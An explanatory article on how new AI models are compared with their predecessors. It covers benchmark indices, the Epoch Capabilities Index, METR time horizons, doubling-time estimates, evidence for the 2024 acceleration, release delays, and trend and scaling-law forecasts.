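# How fast new AI systems surpass their predecessors, and how their capabilities are evaluated around release

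## What does it mean for a new AI system to surpass the one before it?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and other data. It can answer questions, write software and, when a developer connects it to tools such as a web browser, work through long tasks as an agent. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies compete to build the most capable models, and they release nearly every new model with test results that show it outperforming an older one. The meaning of those results depends on which older model the developer chose for comparison and how each model was tested.

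### From training to release

Training has two broad stages. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of documents. During post-training, the developer adjusts the model, partly with examples of good behaviour and partly with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a successful answer. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. Each checkpoint is a working model, and two from the same month can behave differently. Staff test the promising ones and often use them inside the company before any customer sees them.

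Public release tends to come in steps. When OpenAI launched its flagship GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first gave access to a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow over the coming days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Some models are never released to the public. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that safety concerns had forced OpenAI to abandon the planned rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Others are released but soon replaced. GPT-6.1 Sol, from OpenAI's cheaper line for everyday work, replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days, according to *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

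Developers may keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so the checkpoint early testers try may differ from the one customers get. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 to some unfavourable early reviews. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that the company believed some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. Outsiders cannot check this without access to both checkpoints.

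### How a test produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, has 70 scientific research tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal, and the model earns credit for a task only if its work passes every check. Because any single benchmark covers a narrow range of tasks, several organisations combine many benchmarks into an index. One of the most cited is Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Its fifth version, from October 2026, is a weighted average of nine benchmarks in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science, and a general category of knowledge and reasoning). Each category makes up a quarter of the total, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

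The effect of a benchmark gain on the headline index depends on the benchmark's weight. Terminal-Bench-Science counts for 15%, so a ten-point gain on it raises the index by 1.5 points. A model could rise five points on the index by gaining five points on every benchmark, or by gaining twenty points on both science benchmarks with no change on the others.

A score also depends on the harness and the reasoning effort. The harness is the software around the model during the test, and it determines which tools the model has, what information it keeps from one step to the next and how many attempts it gets. Reasoning effort is a setting that determines how much computation the model uses for each answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on the index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much per task.

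### Three comparisons that launch claims run together

Most launch claims compare a model with its predecessor, the developer's previous model, but there is still some choice about which model that is. In public comparisons, GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor is GPT-6 Astra, because version 6.1 was never released. GPT-6.1 Sol gained four points over GPT-6 Sol, which was only a week old, and five over GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers had been using before that. OpenAI could accurately have quoted either gain.

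Another comparison is between the frontier, the most capable models available from any developer at a given date, and the frontier at an earlier date. A company can beat its own last model without moving the frontier, as OpenAI did in November with GPT-6.2 Astra. The model scored 62 on the Intelligence Index, up from 57 for GPT-6 Astra, and passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had already reached 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Fable's lead depends on its maximum effort setting. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the two models tie at 62 one step down, at the "xhigh" setting.

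Other comparisons are between a model and itself, after an update or with better tools. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, under the standard harness, and 99.9% under a harness that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted that the model had not changed between the two runs. Changing the test can also change a model's score. Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6 Astra at 53 on version 4.3 of its index and at 57 on version 5 a few weeks later, but the four-point difference is not evidence that the model improved.

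Developers' own figures often mix these comparisons. At the September launch, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra completed tasks on one web-browsing benchmark 1.9 times faster than "the current GPT-5.6 Sol experience". It had updated its Codex harness at the same time, so the figure combines improvements in the model and the software without separating them. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reported that OpenAI had run Astra at xhigh effort and Fable at maximum. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had taken over. The two scores are therefore not strictly comparable, though the result may well hold up under equal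 conditions.

### Gains in one place, losses in another

The November release shows that improvement can be uneven even in the simplest comparison, between a model and its own predecessor. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised that both models would do better on demanding tasks while using fewer output tokens (the fragments of text that developers pay for). The independent scores in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) partly support this. The table lists them alongside OpenAI's own result on GDPval v2, its internal test of long professional assignments.

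| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra against GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol against GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v5 | +5 (57 to 62) | +2 (55 to 57) |
| Coding Agent Index | no change | −3 |
| GDPval v2 | +6.2 | +5.3 |
| Price per million input/output tokens | $8/$40 (20% lower) | $2/$10 (unchanged) |

The Coding Agent Index is a separate composite, which Artificial Analysis ran here in OpenAI's own Codex harness at maximum effort. Sol's score on it fell mainly because of one component, SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, which tests how well a model answers questions about code. Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on that component because it was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers. The drop did not affect Sol's Intelligence Index score, because SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA is not among that index's nine benchmarks. A programmer who switched to the new Sol because of its two-point gain on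 the Intelligence Index could have ended up with a worse assistant for explaining code.

There are signs that GPT-6.2 Astra is worse than GPT-6 Astra in a second respect, guessing more often at factual questions when it does not know the answer. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed in 59% of such cases. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had put GPT-6 Astra at 51%. The company revised the question set in between, so part of the difference may come from the questions, though it described scores on the two versions as mostly aligned.

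GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol unevenly. In September it scored about 90 rating points higher on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office assignments, but it scored lower on the presentation part of the grade, where GPT-5.6 Sol still led all other models.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses many benchmarks to estimate a single score for each model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and also scores models by subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra came first overall with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. But which model was most capable depended on the subject. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone, while on software engineering alone it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

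This is normal at the frontier. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index, six models each led at least one of its nine benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first overall and led three of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored twelve points lower on the index but had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the two coding benchmarks.

Overall rankings can therefore depend on how the benchmarks are weighted. Artificial Analysis scored Opus 5.5 at 58 overall and GPT-6 Astra at 57. Astra scored higher on Terminal-Bench-Science (63% to 59%), and Opus scored higher on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 (46% to 42%). Each of these benchmarks counts for 15% of the overall score. If Artificial Analysis had dropped FrontierCode and given its weight to Terminal-Bench-Science, Astra would have gained 1.2 points on Opus, about enough to reverse the order. A model's lead holds under any choice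 of weights only if it scores at least as high as the other model on every benchmark.

### How much better is better?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This claim requires more evidence than a claim that the new model is ahead, because it is about the size of the improvement. Astra scored 53 on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47, but it is unclear whether a six-point difference amounts to a leap.

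Measuring how much more capable a new system is than its predecessor requires an interval scale, on which a unit stands for the same amount everywhere. On the Celsius scale, for example, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30. Calling the new system "twice as capable" also requires a true zero, as on the Kelvin scale. There is a strong argument that AI capability has neither an interval scale nor a true zero.

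A benchmark score measures capability only indirectly. A percentage on a mathematics benchmark measures success on those questions. That success is a sign of mathematical ability, which is one part of what people mean by "capability". Higher scores probably still go with greater capability, so the ranking of models roughly carries over, but equal differences in score don't necessarily reflect equal differences in capability.

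Whether progress appears to be speeding up or slowing down can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 70% and 85% on a test. In percentage points, the gains are 20 and then 15, so progress is slowing. In odds of success (right answers per wrong answer), the scores are 1, 2.3 and 5.7, so progress is speeding up. On the logarithm of the odds, which statisticians often prefer, the gains are 0.85 and 0.89, so progress is almost steady. All three scales put the models in the same order, and the test results alone are not a reason to prefer any one of them.

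More elaborate measures have a similar problem. The ECI converts benchmark scores into capability using an assumed S-shaped curve, so the distances between models depend on the shape of that curve. Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, give the odds that one model beats another in a head-to-head comparison, but a model whose reports beat a rival's nine times in ten isn't necessarily nine times better at writing reports.

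The time horizon looks more promising, since its unit is the minute. It measures how long a task can be, in skilled-human working time, for a model to complete it at a given success rate, usually 50%. The evaluation organisation METR estimated it at 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If every minute counted as an equal amount of capability, that 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than the whole history of computing up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. On a logarithmic scale the two models are about 1.3 doublings apart. That sounds more reasonable, but choosing the scale for that reason means judging the size of the advance by intuition, when the measurement was supposed to determine it.

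Claims about speed and acceleration have the same problem. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Progress may really have sped up, but benchmark designers also published many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning from 2024 on. If those tests separate reasoning models more sharply than the old ones did, part of the steeper slope could come from the tests. The evidence for that explanation is suggestive at best, but it is enough that the slope alone doesn't establish that progress accelerated.

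The argument can be pushed too far, though. Quite a lot survives on an ordering alone.

- "This model beats that one on this test" survives, provided that the conditions match and the gap exceeds the noise. The second proviso has teeth. Astra's four-point lead over Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench-Science comes to about three tasks out of 70. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the record-setting models of late 2024 and early 2025 are roughly three to five ECI points wide, which makes Astra's two-point overall lead over Fable 5.1 look thin.
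- Some comparisons of size survive too, namely those where one jump contains the other. The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol is larger than the step from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol on any scale that keeps the three models in order. By contrast, it does not follow from the index that GPT-6.2 Astra improved more than GPT-6.2 Sol did. Sol climbed from 55 to 57 and Astra from 57 to 62, on separate stretches of the scale, and a point may be worth more on one stretch than on the other.
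- Amounts in money or hours need no theory of capability. GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra's index score at about 15% of the cost per task, and 15% means what it appears to mean.

A steady trend in an index can also help a forecaster predict the next model's index score, whatever the units stand for.

An ordering of AI systems is enough to measure the pace of overtaking, because one can count the days between one record and the next without knowing how large either record was. But the count depends on how developers release their improvements. A company can set ten records by releasing an improvement in ten instalments, or one by holding the model back for six months and releasing the same improvement all at once.

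## How quickly have new systems overtaken earlier ones?

The fastest well-documented case comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. That version had trained for several months, partly on records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero surpassed the Lee Sedol version after about 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100 games to none under the time limits of the original match. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four of Google's AI chips, while the older program used 48.

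Later in 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which applied one general method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after about four hours of training, and Elmo, a leading shogi program, after about two. Critics objected that the first chess match was unfair to Stockfish, which had too little memory and a fixed minute per move. DeepMind then ran a 1,000-game match under more normal conditions, and AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest.

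These training times don't reflect the amount of hardware used or the time researchers needed to invent the method. AlphaZero used about 5,000 chips to generate its practice games. Researchers submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper in April 2017, thirteen months after the match in Seoul.

The case is clear because "surpass" has an exact meaning in Go. One program surpasses another if it wins more than half their games under stated conditions, and anyone with both programs can replay the match. Language models have no such match, because the better of two models can depend on the task. The nearest equivalent is to show people two models' answers and ask which they prefer, but then the result depends on the judges' taste. Researchers therefore estimate a model's strength indirectly, mainly with the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon.

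### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Chess ratings turn the difference between two players' strengths into a probability of winning. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, use much the same idea with a benchmark in place of the opponent. Each model has one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which determines how quickly scores climb as models improve. For a benchmark that runs from 0% to 100%, the expected score is

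score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Suppose that a model scores 73% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. Its capability, C, is then 155. Another model scores 27% on a harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 165 and the same slope, which gives it a capability of 160. The second model is five points stronger, even though its score is much lower and the two models never took the same test.

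The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and slope together with the models' capabilities, which is possible because many models have results on several of the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used it to combine results from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. In the public version of the index, Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Some of the results come from developers, who may choose flattering ones, so Epoch adds its own test runs and results from independent leaderboards.

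All the scores come from a single calculation, so new data can change old ones. In an analysis with data to December 2025, Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0. By September 2026, it had GPT-5.2 slightly ahead, at 153.3 to 153.1. The order can flip without either model changing, so a change of lead can appear in the record, or disappear from it, months after the release it is attributed to.

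### How the time horizon works

METR starts from people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks, and takes an average of their successful times. For tasks that nobody completed, it estimates the time. Each model then attempts each of about 230 tasks several times. METR (2026) fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

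Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

A model with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and b equal to 1 has a predicted success rate of 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, on 30-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. On eight-hour tasks, its predicted success rate is 20%. If b were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be 120 minutes, but the 80% horizon would be only 7.5 minutes. Real curves tend to be shallow. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a 50% horizon of about twelve hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour.

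The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The fit can also lengthen a model's horizon when the model fails easy tasks. The curve has to come close to 100% success for very short tasks. If a model fails a few of them, the best-fitting curve becomes shallower, and a shallower curve can take longer to fall to 50%. METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon dropped from twelve hours to nine, even though the hypothetical results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, as one would expect.

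### The record since GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it led the ECI for about a year. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took it, and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. The second-longest, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

The 17 changes in 28 months only partly reflect competition between companies. In Epoch's table, nine of them moved the lead from one company to another, and in the other eight, one OpenAI model replaced another. Some of these replacements were barely new systems. GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5 by 0.3 points, and o3-pro took it from o3 by less than half a point. The seven-week figure is therefore a fair measure of how long the best score lasts, but a poor measure of how long a rival takes to catch up.

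GPT-4 led this index for a long time before Claude 3 Opus passed it by only 0.3 points, so the top score hardly moved for a year. Progress may have been slow in 2023, or GPT-4 may have been so unusually advanced for its time that the rest of the industry spent the year catching up. Both are probably partly true.

Claude Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro on the ECI in June 2026, ending a long run in which OpenAI and Google had led. ProPakistani reported the scores as 161 and 160, and noted that Anthropic had last led with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the ECI.

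The lead on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index also passed from Gemini 4 Carbon to Fable 5.2 that autumn. On 18 November, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Google had released Gemini 4 Neon, a small improvement on Carbon. A new version can still score much higher than the last on particular tests. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, against 56.3% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5.2 still trailed Carbon by 2.5 percentage points.

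### How many changes of lead does the evidence support?

In Epoch's table of 1 September 2026, the ECI lead has changed twelve times since September 2024, when o1-mini became the first reasoning model to hold it. The median step from one leader to the next was about 2.2 points, which is less than half the width of the 90% confidence intervals around the leaders' scores, typically about five points.

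The six-point jump from o1-mini to o1 is the only one of the twelve steps in which the new leader's interval lies wholly above the old leader's. GPT-5 has no interval because Epoch fixed its score at 150, but that score lies inside the intervals of the leaders before and after it.

This is a strict test, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is fairly certain. If the errors in the scores were independent and roughly bell-shaped, Gemini 3 Pro's 2.8-point lead over GPT-5 Pro would also narrowly pass at the 90% level. But the errors are probably not independent, because all the scores come from one fit to shared benchmarks. Some errors therefore raise or lower the scores of neighbouring models together, without changing the gap between them. More than two of the changes may be well supported, but we can't work out how many from the published intervals.

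Skipping some of the leaders gives a firmer count. In the sequence o1-mini, o1, o3, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, each model's interval lies wholly above the one before. That makes five clear steps between September 2024 and April 2026. The evidence therefore supports a new best model roughly every four months much better than it supports one every seven weeks.

Time horizons are no sharper. The table below gives estimates that METR published in January 2026, before a later correction.

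| Model | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

The intervals for every neighbouring pair of models in the table overlap, even where the estimate doubled. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, released less than six months apart, are the closest models with separate intervals. Here too, the intervals make the ranking look less certain than it is, because they account for the possibility that METR could have picked quite different tasks, which would have affected every model's score. The number of minutes is still uncertain, and METR (2026) cautioned in a note on the measure's limits that many people overstate its precision.

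### Doubling times

METR measures the speed of progress by how long the frontier's 50% horizon takes to double. Its original estimate, from March 2025, was about seven months. In January 2026 it published a second version of the measurements, with 228 tasks, up from 170, and more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
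|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | about 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | about 7 times |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | about 17 times |

(The revised figure from 2019 uses the original scores for the oldest models, which METR did not test again.)

Forecasts depend heavily on the period used. Extending the seven-month trend gives less than fourfold growth in horizons over a year, while extending the trend since 2024 gives 17-fold growth. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, had estimated from earlier data that horizons doubled about every three and a half months, or grew about tenfold a year, and suggested that the choice of coding tasks might explain part of that growth. The shortest period also has the least data. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the revised estimate from 2023 onward, but none for the estimate from 2024 onward.

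The measured pace of progress also depends on the tasks used. When METR revised its task set, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while its estimate for one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The new estimates show faster progress since 2023 mainly because the tasks changed. METR considers the new set better overall but accepts that the two sets probably measure slightly different trends.

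On 3 March 2026 METR removed a penalty on steep curves from its fitting procedure. The penalty had mistakenly made all the curves slightly too shallow and inflated the horizons of the strongest models. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The January doubling times predate this correction, so they are slightly too short.

Cutting recent horizons by 20% would remove about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at the fastest rate in the table. Spread over the whole period since 2024, the cut would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only a few days. Other defensible ways of drawing the curve would lower recent horizons by up to 35%, which is a little under two months of progress at the same rate. Errors that are large in hours have much less effect on the trend, because it spans many doublings, but they matter a great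 deal when judging whether a particular model's horizon is eight hours or twelve.

The ECI provides a rough check on these estimates. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At the ECI frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's revised figure for models from 2023. The agreement is reassuring but not independent confirmation, because the five-point rule came from comparing the two measures on existing models.

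By May 2026, METR's time horizon measure had become hard to use for the most capable models. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch first argued that progress had sped up using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It fitted the scores of record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025 with one straight line, then with two joined lines. The two lines fitted better, with a bend in April 2024. The top score rose by about 8 points a year before the bend and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch found a similar bend in METR's time horizons in October 2024, with a smaller speed-up of 40%.

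The size and date of the speed-up are much less certain than the headline suggests. Epoch's 90% interval for the speed-up on the ECI runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and its interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Ho and colleagues had found in simulated data that their method could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but real releases are evidently messier.

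The speed-up doesn't seem to come only from using GPT-4 as the starting point. GPT-4 was so far ahead of its rivals that almost any trend line starting from it would look flat at first and steeper later. But the analysis with data back to 2021 includes the rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about seven points in a year, and the later trend is still nearly twice as steep.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) ran a stronger test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for four measures of capability, then compared how well each curve predicted later models, mainly over the next six months. This is a better test than checking how closely each curve matches the data it was fitted to, since a flexible curve can nearly always match closely. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Across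 those three, the best description was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

Epoch also accounted for improvements being released in instalments. In one version of the test, it drew lines between successive records and compared progress day by day, so that frequent releases alone could not look like faster progress. This did not change its broad conclusions.

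The fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their recent training at working under such tight limits. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

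Epoch's main caution is that the three accelerating measures mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers can therefore use reinforcement learning on very large numbers of such problems, and they have deliberately tried to improve in both fields. It may be much harder to speed up progress this way on legal advice or literature reviews, where a program cannot easily tell a good answer from a bad one. It is also difficult to say what caused the acceleration, because developers increased reinforcement learning and let models use more computation on each answer at about the same time.

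AI progress in programming and mathematics very probably sped up around 2024, though the size of the speed-up is uncertain by a factor of about two. It is still unclear whether AI systems began to improve faster in general.

### Release dates are late, and unevenly late

All these trends date a model by its release, which is the easiest date for outsiders to find, but the model exists before then. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release. The AlphaGo Zero researchers submitted their results in April 2017, and the public learned of them in October.

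People outside the developer may also use a model before its public release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that partners in the company's Project Glasswing programme had been using it to find and fix bugs before the public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos. The timing doesn't prove that Mythos found them, but measuring the model's effects only from its public release would miss the effects of the partners' earlier use.

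Independent measurements come even later. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model's time horizon, and it publishes the result only after the model is public. When METR updated its chart in May 2026, it had no time horizon estimate for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April.

A delay between training and release distorts the apparent pace of progress only if its length changes. If every developer waited three months, every point on the chart would move three months to the right and the slope would stay the same. But if two models finished training a year apart, and the developer held the first for seven months and the second for one, their releases would be only six months apart and progress would look twice as fast as it was. Over a longer period the effect is smaller but still noticeable. If 30 months of progress were released over 24 months, the apparent rate would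 be a quarter too high. If safety testing made the delays longer, progress would look slower than it was.

Delays also make it harder to tell which company is ahead. At 14 ECI points a year, two months of progress is about 2.3 points, slightly more than the typical step between one leading model and the next. A company could therefore appear to trail its rival by that much only because it tested its model for two months longer. A model that is never released, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, doesn't appear on the chart.

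## Can the next jump be forecast before release?

Forecasters can predict the best score on a broad index several months ahead with surprising accuracy. They are much worse at predicting one model's score on one test, and they have little evidence for predicting whether a particular ability will appear.

### Extending the trend

The simplest method uses only the dates and scores of past record-setters, drawing a straight line through them and extending it. Ho and colleagues did this in late 2025, using the scale that underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) but with larger units. They estimated that the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending the line to October 2028 predicted a further gain of about three times that gap.

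This forecast converts to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval is wide because the time horizon grows exponentially with the capability score, so a modest difference in the slope produces a very large difference in the time horizon after three years.

Ho and colleagues tested how the method could fail by imagining a forecaster who extended the line in September 2024, just as the first reasoning models appeared. They chose that date because it was close to the worst possible time to make a forecast. The forecast was only slightly too low over the following year, even though progress sped up just after that date.

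A forecast based on data to December 2025 can now be tested on models released since then. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used data to that date and reported that the frontier was rising by 15.5 ECI points a year. The leading model in that data was Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, with a score of 154.0. The forecasts below start from that score and add 15.5 points a year. The actual scores for the first four models come from the September 2026 edition of Epoch AI's data, and the score for GPT-6 Astra comes from Epoch's later report on that model.

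| Model | Release date | Forecast ECI | Estimated ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 157.3 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.5 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 160.6 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.6 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 166.2 | 166 |

The largest error is 1.1 points, or less than a month of progress. The errors could have been much larger. If progress had slowed to its pre-April 2024 pace of about 8 points a year, Astra would have scored less than 161.

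Some of this accuracy is luck. Every forecast in the table would have been almost a point lower if it had started from Epoch's later estimate for Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1. Epoch's 90% interval for the rate of progress was 13 to 18 points a year, and changing only the rate within that range moves the forecast for Astra from 164.3 to 168.2.

The table also makes the method look more accurate than it is, because it includes only models that set records. Between 9 June and the end of August, no model in Epoch's data beat Claude Fable 5. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, and both scored about a point lower than Fable. A forecast of the best score on 31 August would have been 3.6 points too high, but the same trend line was almost exactly right three days later, when Astra came out.

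Epoch AI allows for more uncertainty in its own forecast. It fitted a line to the record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 and used it to estimate the next record-setter's score. For a model released on 3 September, the central forecast was 165.3, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8, which is about four times as wide as the typical step between successive leading models. The line can therefore roughly predict how capable the best models will be at the end of the year (Epoch's central forecast is 170, with an interval of 166 to 176). It can't predict which company will lead or whether a particular launch will be a big or small step.

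It also fails if the pace changes, and forecasters cannot easily avoid this by switching to a steeper trend line whenever progress appears to speed up. When Ho and colleagues ran their acceleration test on simulated data in which progress never sped up, the test still found an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

### Predicting performance from training compute

A developer has better information than a list of past scores, because it knows how much computation ("compute") it will use in training. As compute grows, a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next fragment of text, tends to fall along a smooth curve:

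loss = a × C^(−b) + c

Here C is the training compute, c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and a and b determine how quickly the remaining loss shrinks as compute grows. The developer trains a series of small models, fits the curve to their losses and uses it to predict the loss of the large model.

OpenAI used this method for GPT-4. It predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and its success rate on part of a coding benchmark from models trained with at most a thousandth. Both predictions were close. But final loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, and the coding forecast covered only one kind of task. Developers also now get much of a model's performance from post-training, which the pre-training curve doesn't include.

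In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to predict scores after post-training. They collected results on six benchmarks for thousands of open-weight models, which anyone can download and adjust. For each benchmark they fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. The curve estimates what a good developer can achieve with a given amount of compute. At 10^24 arithmetic operations, for example, the estimates are 54% on hard competition mathematics and 83% on a test of following instructions.

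They then divided the models into four periods by date, fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. If the curve still held, 98% of the newer models would score at or below it. On the four of six benchmarks that test knowledge and reasoning, the actual share stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On mathematics, newer models exceeded the curve more often than expected, and the score achievable with the same compute kept rising. The same happened to a lesser extent on instruction following.

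A curve that was far too high would still meet the two-point margin, because the share of models below it can't exceed 100%. Zhang and colleagues also used a second measure of error that penalises a curve for being too high, and this error stayed stable on the same four benchmarks. By that measure, the curve's average error on newer models was about a fifth lower than that of a single fixed score that ignored compute. Knowing a model's compute helps, but many models released within a few months of each other score about the same anyway.

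Zhang and colleagues deliberately avoided extrapolation, testing the curve only on amounts of compute it had already covered. This is a more serious limit for forecasting the next jump. The results support a forecast for a new model of familiar size, but a frontier developer usually wants to know about a model larger than any before it.

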